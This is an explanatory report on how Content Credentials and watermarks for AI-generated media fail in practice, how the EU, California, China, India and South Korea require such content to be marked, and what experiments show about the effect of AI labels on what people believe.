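Most pictures and videos reach people without Content Credentials, because nobody attached any or because a website removed them. Credentials that remain can contain false statements, and viewers can misunderstand accurate ones.

### Records lost on upload

C2PA acknowledges that its standard doesn't protect against the complete removal of a manifest. Removing one takes no skill, and social networks often do it automatically. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube warned viewers. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to see.

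A platform can also read a manifest, discard it and show its own label. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested such labels in March 2026. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI-generated content.

| Platform | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
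| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, when the five together labelled 169 of 516 posts. Even so, the March test was easy, because the files came from three of the best-known AI companies and nobody was trying to hide their origin.

IPTC attributes many of the failures to incompatible formats. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which puts its AI notice in ordinary photo metadata instead of a C2PA manifest. Pinterest could read Meta's notice and OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, which follow a different version of the standard. Each platform missed one of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the notice in both formats,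 which would take little work and would help whenever a company is willing to disclose.

Credentials are also rare on news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that by July 2026 its survey had found credentials in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, and no camera maker or news publisher had signed any. One image no longer matched its credentials, which typically happens when a website's delivery software recompresses a file. The survey can't distinguish images that lost their credentials in publishing software from those that never had any.

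If a file loses its Content Credentials, C2PA's durable credentials use a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy of the manifest. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), who work for C2PA co-founder Microsoft, favour the watermark. A watermark link should survive most ordinary uploads, but it works only if someone has stored the manifest and the reader's software looks for it. An attacker who can remove the watermark can still break the link.

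Keeping the manifest would be simpler for platforms. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download it, and California has passed a law requiring large platforms to make provenance information conspicuously available. Joining C2PA has not been enough. Meta sits on the steering committee, yet Instagram came last in the audit, and Indicator found that Meta's generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials. TikTok joined after the audit, so the audit can't show whether membership will change TikTok's behaviour.

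### Valid signatures on false statements

In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. In an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon told users that it had confirmed a fault on September 4 and suspended the service, and that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported the decision. Nikon told users that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid, so honest photographers lost their proof too.

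Revoking a certificate helps only if verification tools check for revocation. PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do this by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his fake failed verification.

The problem persisted into 2026. For *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tried the fake in two tools months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional because asking an authority about a particular certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues think tools should instead download lists of revoked certificates, which would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids this.

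Their study includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, meaning that they described the system mathematically and searched for ways an attacker could make its parts disagree. They found that C2PA met none of the five security goals they tested, two of which were its own and three of which they considered essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | Set by | Problem |
|---|---|---|
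| Detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA | Tools may accept signatures made with a stolen key |
| Detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | The same |
| Camera and checking tool agree on the time-stamp | The researchers | An attacker can replace the time-stamp unnoticed |
| Different tools reach the same verdict | The researchers | Approved tools contradicted each other |
| Detect changes to any part of the file | The researchers | The standard lets signers leave some data unprotected |

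The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp, so the researchers were able to change the date on a picture, and a checking tool displayed the new date without a warning. Google's Pixel 10 Pro also leaves a photo's location unprotected. When the researchers changed the location, an approved tool displayed the false one. If the photographer in the hospital example had used this phone, a forger could have made the candidate's visit appear to have happened in another town.

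Content Credentials can also expire. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues describe the underlying hashes and signatures as battle-tested and blame the way C2PA assembled them. Three of the five goals go beyond what C2PA promises, and C2PA allows unprotected data partly so that people can remove a location for privacy. The revocation gap is more serious because it undermines the other two goals, which are C2PA's own. The researchers advise against relying on credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

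The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the changes the researchers suggested, but the researchers found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

C2PA's supporters point to its conformance programme as a safeguard against badly made products. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) promotes the top security level of the Pixel 10's camera app. But the photo with the altered location came from the same range of phones, so a high security level does not make everything a checking tool displays reliable. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an early version of the programme, 0.1, certified products without a technical review. They say it relied largely on companies' own reports.

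Young and colleagues are more positive about the programme, which they say now enforces security levels that checking tools could show to readers. But they conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results, and that cameras need secure hardware to make their records trustworthy. The Nikon case supports this conclusion. Better conformance tests could prevent similar faults, but they can't stop someone from using an approved product to sign a false caption.

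### When the record and the watermark disagree

A signed record can also mislead by omission, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) gave 500 AI-generated images an invisible watermark, then signed them with credentials that described only a human edit. All 500 signatures were valid, so a reader who checked only the record could miss that AI made the images, even though the watermark still identified them as AI-generated.

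The researchers uploaded one of the images to a public Content Credentials checking tool, which presented it as human-edited. The tool warned that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate, but a certificate from a trusted authority would have avoided that warning. The tool could not check for the watermark.

Their remedy is to compare the two signals. If a valid record doesn't disclose AI but the picture has an AI watermark, the software flags a contradiction. If the record does disclose AI, the two agree. The method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. The researchers had altered 1,500 of those 2,000 before signing them, by compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

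A perfect score is weak evidence of how well the check would work in public use. The researchers used one especially durable watermark and knew exactly what message to look for, and their test included no genuine photographs. A public service would need access to many companies' detectors, and not all of those companies share them. The check would also miss a fake whose watermark an attacker had removed, an outcome that Nemecek and colleagues consider arguably more dangerous than a contradiction.

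A contradiction between a file's Content Credentials and its watermark doesn't show which is wrong, since someone could have forged a watermark on a real photo. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* sensibly treats a disagreement as a reason for a person to investigate. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA require editing software to check for a watermark before signing a file, which would catch some misleading records before publication.

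### Records that people miss or misread

Ide, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Signals of Provenance*, interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision, and watched them examine posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' AI labels and relied on titles, descriptions and comments instead. Some labels were in a video's description or behind a menu. C2PA's "cr" symbol is mainly visual, so it may be of little use to people who rely on screen readers. With only 28 participants, the study can't estimate how much of the public misses the labels, but it shows that displaying a label doesn't ensure that people find it.

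People who do notice a credential may read too much into it. Ide and colleagues cite earlier research in which people confused the credibility of a provenance record with that of the picture. C2PA's advocates may have contributed to this confusion, since Golaszewski and colleagues found that some promotional material and public statements overstated what the technology could do.

It is a mistake to treat missing credentials as evidence that a picture is fake. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* argues that in an ideal system people would distrust any picture without credentials. That rule could work if nearly every camera and publisher used the standard. In IPTC's sample of news images, people following it would have distrusted 6,830 out of 6,845.

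Young and colleagues recommend that makers of public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving weaker evidence to forensic investigators. People would then see fewer misleading records, but many honest photographers with older cameras might get no benefit from signing their photos. Young and colleagues also want C2PA to develop a consistent display based on research, and they want tools that check credentials to show where a picture was edited. In the hospital example, an outline around the spot where the tree was removed would show readers that AI had not invented the candidate's visit, whereas a bare "AI" label could lead them to dismiss the whole photo.

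A better display would correct some of these misunderstandings, but it can't help people who never look at it. TikTok is also planning an AI literacy hub in its app, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Teaching users what a label means will do little to help them with the many AI-generated posts that TikTok fails to label.

### Files that never had a record

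People who want to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't attach credentials. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which only 18% used C2PA-style labelling and 38% had adequate watermarking. Users of open-weight models can also turn marking off. Nemecek and colleagues did this in their own experiment by disabling the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL.

A company that supports the standard may not use it in every product. In October 2025, The Washington Post found that OpenAI attached credentials to videos from the Sora app but not to those from the version for software developers. Some genuine photos also lack credentials. PetaPixel criticised Samsung for marking only AI-edited pictures, which left ordinary photos with no proof of origin. It also reported that camera makers and publishers were waiting for each other to adopt the standard.

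Defenders of the standard can reply that it benefits honest publishers even if liars never sign anything. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, provides some support. They showed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles with or without provenance labels. The labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. Trattner and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), found that labels helped people identify manipulative content but reduced trust in credible sources.

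The newer result is only partly reassuring, because the labels raised trust even though the researchers had made up some of the missing details and used placeholder text for the editing history. A dishonest publisher with a valid signature might gain trust the same way. The experiment also left out AI-generated images, so it can't show whether the labels help people tell real pictures from fakes.

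Credentials offer firmer protection against impersonation. If a broadcaster signs everything it publishes and its audience knows this, an unsigned clip that imitates its news programme should make viewers suspicious. This works only if they get the clip from a site that preserves credentials, because on a platform that removes them, the real broadcast would be unsigned too. The broadcaster's signature also would not help anyone judge a supposed bystander's video of a candidate, because few people would expect a bystander to sign it.

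## Which laws require AI content to be marked, and what exactly must be done?

The European Union, California, China, India and South Korea have laws on marking or labelling AI-generated content. The EU requires hidden marks on text, images, audio and video. California's law doesn't cover text. It will extend to large platforms in 2027 and camera makers in 2028. China and India already require platforms to check what users upload, but the EU's marking rules don't.

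### The EU's two duties

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

Suppose a political campaign in an EU country uses an AI video generator to make a video in which its opponent appears to say something they never said. The generator's developer has to supply the hidden mark, and the campaign has to add a visible label. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the developer's hidden mark doesn't satisfy the campaign's duty to label the video.

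Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that a deepfake can show an object, place or event as well as a person, provided the content resembles something that exists and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic fake photo of a real polling station on fire would therefore need a label.

If the campaign also texts voters with a chatbot, Article 50(1) requires the chatbot's provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, should also disclose whom they are acting for.

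These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. Deployers got no extension, so a campaign using an older generator has had to label its deepfakes since August.

### What the EU rules leave out

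Article 50(2) doesn't apply when a system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. The European Commission (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as an example. Some companies mark such text anyway. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (2026) reports that Claude's watermark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread.

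The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words and image captions, and data that only machines will read from the marking duty. Code is one of the hardest kinds of text to watermark, so excluding it makes the duty easier to meet.

According to Barnes & Thornburg, the labelling duty for text applies only if the text is published, informs the public and concerns a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. Such text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A grammar check doesn't count as a review. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written report on hospital funding without a label if an editor has reviewed it, but a website that publishes such reports automatically must label them. The exception doesn't extend to deepfakes, so an editor who approves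 a deepfake video still has to label it.

The EU has a lighter rule for deepfakes that are evidently artistic or satirical. Their makers must still disclose the AI content, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits. Under this rule, the New York candidate who defended an unlabelled AI ad as satire would still have had to disclose the use of AI.

Private use is a larger gap. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no labelling duty, and under the guidelines this includes deepfakes they post on social media. A supporter who makes a deepfake of a politician may therefore be able to post it without a label, unless they are acting for the campaign. The provider of the AI generator must still mark the file.

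Platforms that only distribute other people's content aren't deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would be liable if someone removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread it online.

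These rules can apply to companies outside the EU. They cover a provider that sells its system in the EU or whose system produces output that people use there, though unforeseeable use alone shouldn't trigger them. They also cover a deployer that expects its content to reach people in the EU, including one that posts a deepfake on the open internet.

### Fines and supervision

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine for breaking the marking rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to missing labels. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

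The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. That should include ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most deployers, including political campaigns. If a deceptive video lacks both the required mark and the required label, the AI Office could therefore handle the missing mark while a national authority handles the missing label.

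Regulators have had little time to act. Until December 2, 2026, they couldn't penalise a provider for failing to mark the output of a system that was on the market before August.

### What the Code of Practice asks of providers

Article 50 doesn't specify a marking technique, but the voluntary code that the Commission published on June 10, 2026 does. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no single technique was good enough for most content. Companies that sign the code therefore promise to combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark wherever the format allows it.

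| Output | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required from about 200 tokens |
| Text in a chat or on a web page, 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required |
| Shorter text in a chat or on a web page | Not possible | Not required |

Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, to fall as watermarks improve. For now, most messages that a campaign's chatbot texts to voters would be too short to need a watermark, so voters would have to rely on the chatbot's disclosure that it is a machine.

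The metadata must record that AI generated or altered the content. Companies can add details, such as the system's name or the kind of edit. The Code gives removing an object as an example of an edit, which suggests that using AI to remove a tree from the photo of the hospital opening would go beyond standard editing. When a user uploads a file for editing, the system should preserve any marks already in the file's metadata as far as possible. Signatories also promise to forbid users from tampering with those marks, and not to sell or promote tools designed to remove them.

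Signatories must also provide a free detector so that people can check for the marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and authorities always get free, unlimited access. Signatories must delete an uploaded file immediately after checking it, and say whether the result came from metadata, a watermark or something else.

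Companies can restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because detection is less reliable for text. This limits false accusations but prevents most readers from checking the watermark themselves. For example, a voter could check a campaign video but might not be able to check a campaign article.

### Tests without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover different kinds and lengths of content, including unmarked content to measure false alarms. They must also cover ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation, as well as deliberate removal and forgery of marks.

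The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies can use their own. The marks have to work only as far as is "technically feasible", taking cost and the state of the art into account. A company whose text watermark disappears after paraphrasing could argue that nobody has a better one, and Meta's tests would support that argument. But the Commission's guidelines say technical feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, so a company can't excuse a poor mark by saying it lacks the skill to make a better one.

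The Code does set a deadline for making detectors work together. By February 2, 2027, signatories must do at least one of the following:

- adopt a common method for sending a file to the right company's detector
- put a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use
- join a shared detection service that other signatories can also join
- find another solution that works about as well

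A signpost would spare a platform from running every company's detector on every file, but only while the signpost survives.

### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. The developer of a free image generator that people can download and use straight away must therefore ensure that its pictures are marked. If a model must first be built into a product, Article 50 places the marking duty on whoever turns it into a system, not on the model's developer. A campaign that built its own video generator from downloaded weights would probably be both provider and deployer. It would then have to mark and label its own deepfakes, though a campaign that wanted to deceive voters would have little reason to comply.

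An early draft of the Code would have imposed firm duties on model developers that signed it. According to Slaughter and May, the final version only encourages them to build in marks, in line with Article 50, which applies to systems. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, had argued for stronger rules in its comments on the second draft, warning that people spreading disinformation would face "zero friction". It wanted developers to build marks into their models during training, people who retrain the models to preserve those marks where feasible, and websites that host models to ensure the marks remain.

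That proposal would make unmarked generators harder to find, but it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

### What a label looks like

Deployers that sign the Code promise to use a label built around the capital letters "AI". They can use a free EU icon or design an equivalent. The icon has a basic version, a version for content that AI generated entirely, and a version for content that AI modified. In user tests in several EU countries, people found icons with an explicit word such as "modified" clearer and easier to notice.

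The label must be visible without a click, for example in the top right corner of a picture. In a video, it must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. An audio deepfake normally needs a short spoken notice at the beginning. YouTube's notice on The Washington Post's Sora video would not have met these rules, because viewers had to open the description to see it. However, the rules bind the deployers that sign, and YouTube was only distributing the video.

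Publishers that rely on the editorial exception must have a review policy and name someone responsible. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can keep their existing procedures. The Code doesn't require a record of each review, but Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to keep evidence because an undocumented review would be hard to prove.

### Who has signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, but signing it does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the Commission, the main benefit of signing is that companies can rely on the Code's measures throughout the EU. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities may assess those measures separately.

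About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). About half were small, recently founded companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers. The signatories of the part for deployers were more varied and included Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the European Court of Auditors.

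Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI are not on the Commission's published list of signatories. Nor is Adobe, although it co-founded C2PA. Their absence doesn't exempt them from Article 50 or show that their content is unmarked. Meta signed this code, although it refused to sign the EU's code on general-purpose models.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on August 2, 2026, after an amending law, AB 853, delayed it by seven months. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California. It covers images, video and audio but not text.

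Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free public detector and let users add a visible label. A campaign could leave the label off, so the Act itself doesn't guarantee that voters see one. Barnes & Thornburg reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A violation lasting 30 days would cost $150,000, far less than the EU's maximum fine.

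AB 853 extends the Act to other parties:

- **From January 1, 2027**, social networks, search engines and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely used standard, show users what it reveals and avoid knowingly removing it.
- **Also from January 1, 2027**, websites that host AI systems for download must not knowingly offer generators that lack the required marks. This is close to what WITNESS wanted from the EU.
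- **From January 1, 2028**, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must give users the option of signed provenance data and turn it on by default, where feasible.

The platform rule addresses the loss of Content Credentials on upload. It won't help with a file that never had any, because platforms don't have to look for other signs that AI was used.

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose AI-generated content, though existing consumer law bans deceptive uses such as fake reviews. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't itself suspend any state law. State laws could also be challenged on free speech grounds. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a separate California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating free speech. The Transparency Act may be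 easier to defend, because it regulates marks and tools and doesn't restrict what people can say about a candidate.

### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require both visible and hidden labels. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

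Chinese platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell viewers what they find. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If only the uploader declares it, the platform says that the file may be AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content. These rules give platforms a way to deal with unmarked fakes, but the "suspected" label depends on after-the-fact detection, which produces false alarms. Users can also ask a provider for a copy without a visible label, but they then become responsible for labeling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

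India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them prominently and, where feasible, add permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the content if it is synthetic. The rules exempt routine editing and don't require labels on ordinary AI-written text. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, which could cost it more than a fixed fine.

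South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and must mark its output as AI-generated. For ordinary content, the mark can be readable only by machines, provided the company also notifies the user. Realistic deepfakes need a notice that people can clearly recognise. Fines can reach 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

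### How the laws compare

| Law | Who is bound | Content | Hidden mark | Visible label | Detector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers | Images, audio, video, text | Yes | No | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Deepfakes, some public-interest text | No | Yes | No | Same |
| California, 2026 | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Images, audio, video | Yes | User's choice | Yes | $5,000 per violation per day |
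| California, 2027 | Large platforms | Uploads with provenance data | Must not knowingly remove it | Must show what the data reveals | Must check for the data | Same |
| California, 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Recordings from new devices | On by default | No | No | Same |
| China | Providers, platforms, users who publish | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Yes, in metadata | Yes | Platforms check uploads | Set by other laws |
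| India | Online services and platforms | Realistic images, audio, video | Where feasible | Yes | Large platforms check uploads | Loss of protection from liability |
| South Korea | Companies offering AI products | Text, images, audio, video | Allowed for ordinary content | Yes, for deepfakes | No | Up to 30 million won |

A company that sells the same model everywhere may find it easier to follow the strictest marking rule than to maintain several versions. Anthropic marks the output of its new Claude models worldwide, so American readers may get text with a watermark that no American law requires. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't watermark ChatGPT's text by default in every country. Visible labels are less likely to spread this way, because in the EU the deployer adds them and in California the user can decline them.

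## Does telling people that content is AI-made change what they believe?

Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe that an event shown in a picture or video happened, but they barely reduce how persuasive an argument is. They therefore offer some protection against fabricated evidence but very little against a persuasive chatbot.

### Labels on arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on text with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

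Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have reduced the persuasive effect by less than a fifth. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

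The label didn't change what participants thought about the policy, even though nearly all of those who saw it believed it. In the group with the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

The word "expert" may have given the AI label some authority that a plain "AI-generated" label would lack. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views. Older participants were an exception to the overall result, since their views shifted about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

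Some earlier experiments seem to contradict this result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. But how persuasive people think a message is is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

A label can add even less in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the researchers varied the on-screen notice.

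| Notice | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| EU-style "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

Almost everyone who saw the plain label remembered it. But 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked with an AI.

The longer notice worked because it told people something they didn't know. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Because people saw all of this at once, the experiment can't show which part caused the effect. The effect might weaken as people get used to such notices. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, so the effect might be stronger in real life, where people can refuse to talk at all.

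Campaigns have little reason to volunteer this information, because people who saw the longer notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for the campaign. A campaign could also lie about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Labels on pictures and videos

A video of a candidate taking a bribe is persuasive because it seems to be a recording of a real event. If viewers learn that AI made the video, they lose that reason to believe the bribe happened. An argument for higher hospital spending doesn't depend on its author in the same way, because readers can judge the reasons for themselves.

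The experiments broadly fit this distinction. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, which would be about 5 or 6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

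A plain "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. People may share a picture they doubt because it's funny or suits their politics. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement fell when content had an AI label, which could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled videos on TikTok. But creators had added nearly all the labels in that sample themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

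A deepfake keeps much of its influence even when viewers are told plainly that it is fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe, as well as a real video of the confession with an actor. Before the video, some participants saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The table shows how many then judged the official guilty because of the video.

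| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Real | 90% | 82% | 66% |

When noise hid the confession, only 10% of participants judged him guilty on the basis of the video. Across the three experiments, about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

This may not be irrational, because the official existed only in the experiment and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have treated it as a clue in a story. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave people more background in two experiments with 1,250 participants each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Even when participants were warned about the deepfake and told that the witness had fraud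 convictions, the video kept about half its influence.

A correction may also change what people believe without repairing the damage to someone's reputation. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe that deepfakes were real but did not reverse the harm to the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, but that would be too late for a politician targeted by a deepfake the day before an election.

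### More trust in whatever has no label

If a platform labels some AI-made pictures, people may assume the rest are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Everyone saw 12 posts, six with real photos and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images had labels.

On a 100-point scale, labelling a picture "AI-generated" reduced belief that the event it showed had happened by about 9 points. Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabelled pictures by about 2 points. This side effect is small, but it applies to every picture without a label.

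Suppose 100 fakes are circulating on a platform. In Indicator's audit, LinkedIn labelled 67% of AI posts. At that rate, belief would fall by 9 points for 67 of the fakes and rise by 2 points for the other 33, an average fall of about 5 points. Instagram labelled only 14%, and at that rate belief in the fakes would rise by about half a point on average.

This calculation probably exaggerates the danger. The extra trust went mainly to real photos. Trust in unlabelled AI images rose by only about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. At that rate, labelling 14 fakes would still do slightly more good than harm. People who rarely see labels may also infer less from a missing one.

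Labels can also draw attention away from older kinds of deception. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge posts that combined true or false claims with real or AI-made images. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, which people rejected 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But people in the groups that saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with real photos, which an "AI-generated" label wouldn't flag.

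One remedy is to label genuine content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on news headlines, in which adding "verified" labels to some true stories removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones. YouTube already shows a "captured with a camera" notice on some videos with Content Credentials. But if such notices became common, people might distrust honest photographers whose cameras can't attach these credentials.

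### Doubt about true content

In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels also made people less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none. They seem to have taken the "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim was false.

The same thing can happen with text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A label attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The label also reduced interest in the policy but did not significantly affect support for it. As with the messages about student athletes, telling people that AI was involved did little to change their political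 opinions.

Labeling science posts as AI-made may do the opposite of what supporters of labels want. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made accurate posts less credible. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that disclosure also made false posts more credible. The experiment used only text in the style of a Chinese platform, so the result may not apply to video or to other countries.

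### Real recordings dismissed as fake

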